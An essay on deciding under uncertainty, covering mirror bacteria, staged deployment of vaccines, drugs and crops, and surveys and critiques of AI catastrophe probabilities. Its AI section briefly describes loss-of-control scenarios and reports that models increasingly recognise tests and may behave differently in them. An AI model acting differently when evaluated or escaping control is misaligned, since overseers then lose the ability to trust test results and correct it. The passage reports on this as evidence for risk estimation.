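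Some scientists had looked forward to making mirror life. In their 2012 book *Regenesis*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis suggested that it could be a self-contained system that would not affect other life, as *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts. Church later changed his mind. He and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that immune systems and natural predators might fail to deal with mirror bacteria. They couldn't rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

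Adamala and colleagues put no probability on this harm, but they recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also recommended that funders refuse to support attempts. Most of them had at first been sceptical of the danger, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, but they learned enough to change their minds without building any.

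The two-period calculation helps explain why a small pilot would not be a safe compromise. An organism that copies itself could spread as far from a small pilot as from a large one, so the pilot could lose 1,000 instead of 20. The pilot's expected value would then be 12 − 1,012p, which is lower than the expected value of permitting the product outright at every p below 1. Research that doesn't involve making the organism is the best plan whenever p is above 0.0099.

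Waiting also means giving up little. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits to mirror life beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambition. Its main practical use would be making mirror molecules for medicines, which chemists may be able to produce in sufficient quantities by other means. The molecules themselves can't reproduce, and they are useful partly because the body breaks them down slowly.

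In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) make the same distinction using three questions they first developed for experiments on dangerous viruses. They ask whether the research addresses a problem that people must solve to protect humanity from a significant threat, whether suitable experts have carefully discussed the benefits and risks, and whether researchers can minimise the risks. They judge that research on most mirror molecules largely passes these tests. In their view, research on mirror organisms passes only the second test and fails the other two, because safer ways to make the molecules may be available and even a remote chance of escape is serious if the result could be an existential disaster.

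Official bodies have mostly agreed. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for clear red lines well before anyone can make a mirror organism. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes funders refusing to support the work and a UNESCO committee calling for a moratorium. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, lists work towards mirror organisms among its examples of research that people might misuse. According to Think Global Health, nearly 100 people signed a statement from the 2025 Asilomar meeting that opposed creating mirror life without convincing evidence of safety.

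### The dissenters

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. He complained to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that the warning did not go deeply enough into how the immune system would respond or which drugs might work. He told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*) that short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics should still work. He also said that drug-resistant microbes are probably the greater threat.

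Imperiale and Casadevall agree that the immune system would have some defence, but think it would probably lack an important part of its response. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* (September 2026) reports computer simulations that are evidence against Perrin's view on drugs. Even if he is right about patients, doctors can't treat wild animals and forests. The experts consulted for the UK Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) made this point, although they also thought some current antibiotics could clear an infection.

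The main policy dispute is over timing. Zhu (2025), whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, agrees that scientists should not create anything that endangers health or the environment. But he considers restrictions on basic research premature, because scientists are far from being able to make a mirror organism and dozens of mirror molecules are already drug candidates. He compares them to a ban on copying DNA in bacteria long before anyone used the method to make insulin.

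The comparison partly undermines his argument, because biologists paused some of that research in 1974 and the insulin still arrived eight years later. The comparison is a good argument against a broad or open-ended ban, but Adamala and colleagues did not ask for one. They want no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules, though they would stop researchers from producing certain large sets of components that could lead to an organism.

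Zhu would instead have governments wait to write rules until someone assembles an ordinary living cell from its parts. Making a mirror version from scratch would be much harder, so Zhu expects that there would still be time to write the rules and that people would know more by then. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reply in a RAND report, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, that there are few reliable early warnings and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

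Neither side knows how long the gap after Zhu's checkpoint would be. Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was at least a decade away, while the experts at the British meeting thought decades more likely but couldn't rule out a sudden breakthrough. Governments would have to use that gap to agree on rules and enforce them in every country with capable laboratories. An early ban on making the organism itself is safer and more flexible, because governments can lift a ban but may be unable to remove an organism from the wild.

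Zhu's argument is stronger for the components. The hardest example is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that makes proteins in cells. WHO reports that some scientists see it as a red line, whereas Zhu expects it to speed up drug discovery. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists behind the 2024 warning, told BBC Science Focus that a line drawn just before the final bad outcome is too late, because crossing it even slightly would put the world at risk. But the earlier the line is drawn, the more research it stops, and some of that research would be hard to restart.

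Both sides have interests in where the line goes. Zhu declares competing interests, and Oehm co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins. Participants at a debate in Geneva in June 2026 discussed who funds the research and the warnings. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) notes that public funders in the United States, China and Europe supported the early research, while philanthropies linked to concern about existential risk have been associated with the recent warnings. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't show which claims are wrong.

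### What could count as an all-clear

The British experts thought that people would not understand many of the risks of mirror life unless someone created it. If so, the decisive knowledge would come only from use, and a ban meant to last until the evidence improves could last for ever.

Researchers can learn some things about mirror bacteria indirectly. *Microbial Primer*, published in October 2026, advises against direct experiments but suggests studying how ordinary bacteria cope with mirror-image nutrients, the reverse of the mismatch mirror bacteria would face. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants for studying immune responses and antibiotics without using mirror bacteria. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, also from October 2026, proposes a way to detect mirror life with light in case prevention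 fails.

But indirect tests may give the wrong answer, and the higher the stakes, the more reliable an all-clear has to be. Suppose a harmful organism would do a million units of damage instead of 1,000, the chance of harm is 0.05, and the tests raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. Acting on an all-clear is better than a permanent ban only if the tests would miss fewer than about one in 5,500 harmful organisms. Experiments on separate molecules are unlikely to be that reliable, because a whole bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than its parts, as Zhu notes, or behave in ways nobody thought to test.

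Discovering that mirror organisms already live somewhere on Earth could be much more reassuring, because other life might then be able to cope with them. Zhu, Imperiale and Casadevall all raise the possibility that such organisms exist but have gone unnoticed because standard methods can't grow or detect them. Nobody has found any evidence of them, but researchers can look for them without making any.

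## Staged deployment and monitoring

Staged deployment means introducing a technology in steps that gradually increase exposure, with each step depending on the results of the last. Regulators require it for medicines and genetically modified crops, and companies use versions of it for self-driving cars and AI models. With most new products, a government can limit the damage from a mistake by letting a few people or farms go first. Mirror bacteria are an unusual case because even a small release could spread without limit.

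The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a first exposure small enough that even its worst outcome would be bearable.
2. Decide in advance what to measure and which result will stop the process.
3. Expose the first group.
4. Wait long enough for the harm to appear.
5. Widen the exposure and go back to step 2, hold it where it is, or withdraw the product.

People can do this without agreeing on the odds, but step 1 requires some limit on how bad the worst outcome could be, and step 4 requires some idea of how long the harm would take to appear.

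### A vaccine trial with stopping rules

In 1998 American doctors began giving babies RotaShield, the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. A few vaccinated babies in its trials had developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides inside the next, but too few to rule out chance. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, officials asked doctors to watch for the condition anyway, and suspended vaccination within a year, after 15 reports. Later studies estimated the extra risk at about 1 in 10,000.

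The drug company Merck was then developing a rival vaccine, RotaTeq. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how Merck tested it for the same danger. Half the babies received the vaccine and half a placebo. Staff contacted the parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose. Most of the RotaShield cases had appeared within a week, but the new vaccine might have acted more slowly.

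Whenever doctors confirmed a case, an independent safety board checked whether that baby had received the vaccine and plotted the result on a chart with a line drawn in advance. If the first six cases had all been vaccinated babies, the count would have crossed the line, because a harmless vaccine would produce that result in only one in 64 trials. The board could then have recommended stopping the trial.

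Under a separate rule, Merck could finish the trial only when the data ruled out, with 95 per cent confidence, a risk more than ten times that of the placebo group. The limit was this high because the condition is so rare in young babies that Merck expected only about eight cases among 60,000. The data from the first 60,000 babies did not satisfy the rule, so Merck enrolled 10,000 more.

In simulations, a vaccine as risky as RotaShield had at least an 85 per cent chance of crossing the stopping line, while a harmless one had a 6 per cent chance. RotaTeq finished the trial with similar numbers of cases in both groups. Yet *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* cites studies in several countries that later found 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 babies given RotaTeq or a competing vaccine. That would be two extra cases at most among the trial's 35,000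 vaccinated babies, too few for the trial to detect.

A stopping rule should also account for the harm that stopping would do. Rotavirus was killing about 215,000 young children a year worldwide. A fifth of them were in India, where it killed roughly 1 child in 600. There, a vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would have been well worth a 1 in 10,000 risk of intussusception, a type of bowel blockage. The case was much weaker in the United States, where few children die of rotavirus. India later introduced its own vaccine in stages, and researchers monitoring babies in three states found no increase in intussusception.

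### What a clean stage proves

If a product causes harm at a rate of p per use, the chance that n independent uses cause no harm is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5 per cent chance of no harm is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. To rule out a harm rate of one in a million by this rule, a company needs about three million uses without harm.

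If a harm has probability p in each use, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent uses is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A harm that occurs on average once in 1,000 uses has a 63 per cent chance of appearing in a stage of 1,000 uses, so there is a 37 per cent chance that the stage will not reveal it.

| Uses in the stage | Highest likely rate if no harm appears | Chance of seeing a 1 in 1,000 harm | Chance of seeing a 1 in 10,000 harm |
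|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 35,000 | 1 in 12,000 | Over 99.9% | 97% |

The rule also helps in deciding how fast to expand deployment. After n uses without harm, the rate of harmful events is probably no higher than 3/n, so another n uses should cause about three at most. A regulator who starts with 1,000 harmless uses and doubles the total at each stage needs 12 more stages to pass three million. Multiplying the total by ten each time takes only four stages, but each could cause up to 27 harmful events. With a 42-day wait per stage, the slower plan takes about 17 months and the faster one less than six. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a more elaborate version for self-driving cars, in which each period of safe driving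 tightens a cautious prediction about the next.

All these figures assume that the uses are independent and resemble later ones. A thousand trips along one dry road are closer to a single test than to a thousand. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a car's safe driving in one setting should count in another where bad conditions are less common. With 200 failure-free test scenarios in the new setting, confidence in the car's safety was 84 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raised it only to about 90 per cent, and more would hardly have increased it further.

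When a harm also happens without the product, a study needs a comparison group to tell whether the product adds to it. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who inhaled a painkiller. If none had liver trouble, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases even if the drug was harmless, so they had to compare these patients with others.

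For very safe systems, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. About 1.1 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving car would need some 270 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. No company can drive that far before letting its first car onto a public road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds that prior knowledge can greatly reduce the driving required, if the design gives strong grounds to expect safety.

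*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* goes further and warns that a cautious upper limit can mislead people who use it in later calculations. If 100 patients take a drug and none dies, an analyst who uses the upper limit as the death rate will predict 30,000 deaths per million users, even if the drug closely resembles a safe one.

In the product example, suppose a harmful product would hurt someone once in 1,000 uses. An expert who begins with a 0.05 chance that the product is harmful should lower it to 0.019 after 1,000 uses without an injury and to 0.007 after 2,000. The latter is below the break-even probability of 0.0081, so this expert should now agree to permit the product. An expert who began at 0.0001 wanted to permit it all along, so the two now recommend the same thing even though they still disagree about the odds.

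This works only if the experts agree on how quickly a harmful product's effects would show up. If a harmful product hurt someone once in 100,000 uses, 2,000 uses without an injury would lower the first expert's probability that the product is harmful only from 0.05 to 0.049.

### Medicines before and after approval

*Step 3*, from the American drug regulator (FDA), describes the usual stages of a drug trial. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people for several months to find out what dose the body tolerates. About 70 per cent of drugs go on to phase 2, which involves up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. About 33 per cent of those reach phase 3, which involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years, and 25 to 30 per cent of those move on from phase 3. This means 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases. After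 approval, companies may run further trials with thousands of patients, and doctors report suspected side effects.

The FDA approved Merck's arthritis drug Vioxx in May 1999, partly because it seemed gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, told the US Senate in 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken it before approval, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients found five times as many heart attacks among those taking a high dose of Vioxx as among those taking another painkiller, naproxen. Merck replied that naproxen protected the heart. Researchers had been unwilling to leave patients in pain, so the trial had no placebo group that could show whether Merck was right.

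The FDA added the finding to the drug's label in 2002. In September 2004 a safety board halted a different trial, in which patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks and strokes than patients on a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug within days. By then more than 80 million people had taken it, according to Eric Topol's *Failing the Public Health* (2004).

The early trials were probably too small and short to reveal the danger. Suppose 1 patient in 200 has a heart attack each year and the drug doubles that risk. If 5,000 patients take the drug for three months and another 5,000 do not, about 12 in the first group will have heart attacks, compared with 6 in the second. Even if the drug were harmless, chance would produce a split at least that unfavourable about one time in eight.

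Kweder said the excess over placebo began after 18 months of use. In 2006 the researchers retracted that claim because their statistics did not support it, so the risk may have been there from the start.

Graham (2004), a safety scientist at the FDA, disputed the agency's account in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*. He said that a Merck study before approval had found nearly seven times the usual risk of heart attack, though a ratio like that can come from a handful of cases. He estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. His own study of patient records gave about 28,000, which he considered far too low. Whatever the true number, most of the avoidable harm came after the warning in 2000. Merck had set a stopping rule in advance for the vaccine trial, but nobody had set one for the sale of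 Vioxx.

Regulators often discover a drug's safety problems after approving it. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on limited evidence, between 2011 and 2020. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, half within about two years. Most of the 36 received new warnings, and only two left the market for safety reasons. Research cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* found a lower share for new drugs in general, about a third of those approved between 2001 and 2010.

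### Genetically modified crops

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* applies a "step by step" principle to genetically modified organisms. A plant breeder typically moves from a sealed greenhouse to field trials and then to selling seed. At each step, the breeder may reduce containment and increase scale only if earlier results indicate that the next step is safe. The breeder needs separate permission for field trials and for sale, and must test the crop in ecosystems it could affect. Once the crop is on sale, the breeder must monitor it for delayed and unforeseen effects. The first permission to sell lasts at most ten years.

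Britain ran an unusually large field stage between 1999 and 2003. For each crop, farmers split roughly 60 to 70 fields, planting half of each with a genetically modified, weedkiller-tolerant variety and half with an ordinary one. Researchers found fewer weeds and insects in the modified beet and oilseed rape than in the ordinary varieties, which could mean less food for birds, but more in the modified maize. In 2004 the government opposed growing the modified beet and rape and accepted the maize in principle. The maize result was already going out of date, because most farmers had sprayed the ordinary maize with atrazine, a weedkiller that the European Union was about to withdraw.

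Good results at one stage do not oblige anyone to move to the next. European regulators approved a genetically modified, insect-resistant maize for cultivation in 1998, and in 2025 it was still the only genetically modified crop grown commercially in the European Union. Since 2015 member governments have been able to ban approved crops for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them have done so. The dispute over these crops is largely about what kind of farming people want, so more field trials would not settle it.

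### Adaptive management

In the 1970s the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues developed a related method for managing forests, rivers and fisheries. *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), published by IIASA, a research institute in Austria, summarises it. Scientists, managers and people with opposing interests build a simple computer model together and use it to compare policies. After choosing one, they monitor the results and keep adjusting it. They assume that some effects will surprise them, so they do not try to list every possible effect beforehand. The method is therefore of some use against ignorance, provided that the monitoring covers more than the predicted effects.

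Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist who helped to develop adaptive management, wanted managers to treat their policies as deliberate experiments. In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, Walters (1997) reports that of 25 planning exercises he had joined over 20 years, only seven led to large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. Some groups kept refining their models instead of testing them. Others considered experiments too expensive or too risky for rare species, and some officials and researchers opposed them to protect their own programmes.

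Walters also explains how a small pilot can mislead. He and a colleague proposed less fishing for sockeye salmon in Canada's Fraser River, to see whether the population would recover. Government biologists preferred to raise the number of fish at one or a few spawning sites, which would cost the fishing industry less. But salmon might return to abandoned sites only when the whole river was crowded, so this pilot could have failed even if the full policy would have worked. A small number of migrants can make a large difference. Several thousand pink salmon reached one upriver tributary in the early 1950s, and by the late 1980s several million were returning to that part of the river.

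Governments can manage precautions in the same way. Under British guidance quoted by the RPC, departments that take expensive precautions should monitor the situation continually, set review dates and be ready to act quickly on better information. A government can then loosen a ban in stages, as the United States did with its rules on recombinant DNA.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the basic difficulty in a 1980 book. While a technology is new and easy to change, people do not know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

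In the 1940s, for example, engineers diverted the Santee River in South Carolina into Charleston Harbour. The harbour then trapped more silt, which raised the cost of dredging. But the scheme also generated electricity, and IIASA judged in 1979 that this made it politically impractical to return the river to its course. Engineers did send most of the water back in 1985, more than 40 years after the diversion.

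Staging reduces the dilemma without removing it, because each stage brings new knowledge but also new factories, customers and jobs. Collingridge recommended technologies whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to correct. He also wanted governments to keep alternatives available and to prefer many small units to a few huge ones. A country that plans ten small power stations can stop after the third and still use those three, but it can't use a half-built giant one. However, small units may produce more expensive electricity. Genus and Stirling say that he never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over powerful companies.

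The dilemma is much milder for some products than for others. RotaShield and Vioxx both left the market quickly once their makers decided to withdraw them, because doctors could prescribe something else or nothing. The dispute about whether Vioxx was dangerous had delayed its withdrawal.

### Where staging breaks down

A product can pass through several stages of deployment before a delayed harm appears. If the number of users doubles every year and the harm takes five years to appear, 32 times as many people will be using the product when the first users fall ill. With the average delay of 12 years for the human form of mad cow disease, the factor would be about 4,000. Regulators can wait longer between stages, but people then go without the benefits in the meantime. They can also look for early signs of harm, if they know which harm to expect. Before Vioxx went on sale, researchers checked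 patients' stomachs for ulcers as a sign of future bleeding, but this test could not have revealed a danger to the heart.

Some harms appear only when a product is widely used. A trial of 1,000 refrigerators would never have revealed the damage to the ozone layer. The usual ways to look for such harms are computer models and larger experiments. Walters warns that models leave out processes nobody has measured, and that adding detail can make their predictions worse. A larger experiment exposes more people, and if the harm affects the whole atmosphere, the experiment has no control.

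Other harms, like those feared from mirror bacteria, cannot be contained at any stage. Tests in sealed laboratories or with weakened organisms, the precautions chosen at Asilomar, reveal little about how a normal organism would behave outside. The European Union's directive calls for ways to retrieve modified organisms in an emergency, but retrieval may be impossible once they have spread. If no first exposure has a bearable worst outcome, step 1 rules out starting.

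Finally, people may ignore a stopping rule once they have invested money or reputation in continuing. An independent board with written rules makes this harder, but such boards usually only make recommendations, and their authority ends with the trial. Graham complained that the FDA office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it after approval. He said that managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions about Vioxx. Kweder said that colleagues had raised scientific objections and that Graham had revised his conclusions voluntarily.

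Graham also objected that the FDA treated a drug on the market as safe until it was 95 per cent certain of a danger. He compared this to refusing to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 80 per cent. With a lower standard, the FDA would catch more dangerous drugs, and catch them sooner, but it would also remove more safe ones. Even under the strict standard in the RotaTeq trial, a harmless vaccine had a 6 per cent chance of failing.

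## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated?

Graham and his managers disagreed about how many heart attacks Vioxx had caused, but they knew roughly how many to expect without the drug. Nobody has a similar baseline for AI catastrophes, because none has happened, but people still publish probabilities. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, estimated the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that no data supported the figure. She also mistakenly restated "within the next decade" as "by 2030".

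### Which catastrophes, and what people can measure

People who discuss AI catastrophe usually have one of two events in mind. In a loss of control, AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and nobody can stop them. In mass-casualty misuse, people use AI to kill on a large scale, for example by making a pathogen with its help. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, classifies loss of control as a malfunction and mass-casualty misuse as malicious use.

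Researchers can measure some of the steps towards misuse. They can test whether a model finds flaws in software or gives useful advice about growing viruses, and AI companies have documented cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out after testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But tests of what a model can do don't measure how many people would try to misuse it, or how many of them would fail for some other reason.

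Loss of control is harder to study. Researchers can put a model in an artificial situation and see whether it misbehaves, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A good result is therefore weaker evidence than one from a vaccine trial, because a vaccine can't recognize a trial and behave differently.

### What surveys and panels have found

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. For months they tried to persuade one another, and they could earn money by succeeding. The organisers could not reward anyone for being right about extinction, so they scored those forecasts by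 how well each person predicted what the others would say.

The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. A quarter of them said 0.25 per cent or less, and a quarter said 12 per cent or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent. Few people changed their minds. In a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people with opposing views work through their differences. The worried group's estimate was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

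The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its results are now dated. In 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high figures.

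The answers depend heavily on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question, put to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject before it began. Critics of the 2023 survey suspect it has a milder version of the same problem because worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's methods and describes many of the complaints as misunderstandings.

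The newest detailed figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and come from a survey of its standing panel in May and June 2026. The panel considered a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 per cent of the world's people die within five years. It gave separate answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

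| Survey | Who answered | Harm | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2023 survey | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date given | 5% |
| 2026 panel, slow progress | Experts | Death of over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress | Experts | Death of over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

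The rows don't show a trend, because the questions were different. A disaster could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest to recover, and people could permanently lose control of their future without dying. The panel's experts agreed more with the superforecasters about a smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts' median probability of such an event by 2050 was 62 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 70 per cent.

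### How good the forecasts of AI progress have been

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

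AI's progress in mathematics has continued to surprise forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that in 2025 the median expert and the median superforecaster on its panel both gave about a 20 per cent chance that, by 2030, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. On 20 November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

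The 20 per cent forecast was slightly less wrong than it looks. Under the question's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the institute that awards the prizes accepts the solution, which takes at least two years after publication. Some forecasters may have expected a proof but doubted that the institute would accept it in time.

In April and May 2026 the panel also forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time they take a skilled person. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that a new Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Not every forecast has been too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that forecasters in the project's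 2025 exercise were about right on benchmarks but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue.

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did, but the tournament data do not support the conclusion that their low estimate of extinction is also wrong. People who did well on the 38 questions were no more likely than the others to hold any particular view about extinction. The recent surprises make the panel's rapid scenario, and therefore the higher of the two estimates, more plausible, but we cannot tell from them whether 10 per cent is the right figure for that scenario.

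The forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that researchers' median date for human-level AI in the 2023 survey shifted by more than 69 years when they were asked about automating all labour instead.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore all estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. They accept that people may forecast extinction as an academic exercise. But a government that restricts what people do owes them a justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor think no forecaster can supply one by any of the three usual methods of estimating a probability.

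One way to estimate the probability is to count past cases, but there is no suitable reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A second way is to use a tested theory. Astronomers have one for asteroids because an asteroid is a purely physical system, whereas the future of AI depends on inventions and politics. The third is to rely on expert judgement, but the estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more, even after months of discussion.

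A forecaster with no method to show could still point to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. The first always reports it. The second does too, but never reports less than 1 per cent, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many forecasts would it take to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster gets the better score?

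There are two common ways to keep score. Under log scoring, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Under Brier scoring, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The calculation uses orders of magnitude:

1. The two forecasters differ on only about 1 question in 100.
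2. On those questions, the expected difference in score is about 0.01 under log scoring and 0.0001 under Brier scoring.
3. Averaged over all questions, the difference is therefore about 0.0001 or 0.000001.
4. Luck typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.3. Averaging over N questions divides this by the square root of N.
5. For luck to become clearly smaller than the difference, N must be about 100 million under log scoring and a trillion under Brier scoring.

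No one will ever make that many forecasts. But the totals are so large only because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions. Most of the luck comes from questions on which they would have agreed. If both answer the same questions, that luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1 per cent, about 1,000 are enough. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If someone gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 per cent chance and is right, about three should happen, and there is only a 5 per cent chance that none will.

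A forecasting tournament could expose people who exaggerate the probability of rare events, as long as it asked about many such events whose outcomes would be known within a few years. It still wouldn't reveal much about AI extinction, because someone with an excellent record on bank failures may have no special insight into superintelligence. The lack of a reference class is a bigger problem for the forecasts than the calculation is.

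Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Log scoring further encourages high estimates, because anyone who gives a zero chance to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an unsure forecaster will report the higher end of their range.

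The selection effects are plausible, though nobody knows how large they are. The point about scoring is weaker. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 5.05 per cent. That is higher than many people would guess, but it is the correct figure for an expected-value calculation.

### Three replies

Forecasters reply that people who avoid numbers are still making forecasts, only vaguer ones. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader might take that to mean 1 per cent and another 30 per cent. If they state numbers, they can see how much they disagree, ask which events would change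 their minds, and later check who expected those events.

People can still misunderstand a probability when it is given as a number. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor use this as evidence that numbers communicate badly, but they also rely on a number when they say her figure was about a thousand times too high to count as optimistic. Their objection is stronger against a single number given without reasons than against a range published with its reasoning, which critics can check.

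A second reply is that imperfect reference classes are better than none. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected dozens of them in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) One class consists of species that met a more intelligent rival. In the worst case he found, 67 per cent of large animal species died out after humans arrived. Another class consists of past inventions that seemed threatening, none of which has wiped out humanity. Because a record with no extinctions would imply a chance of zero, he used a standard formula that adds half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the record. This gives a chance of extinction of about 0.6 per cent if the record contains 81 inventions, and about 6 per cent if it contains only seven.

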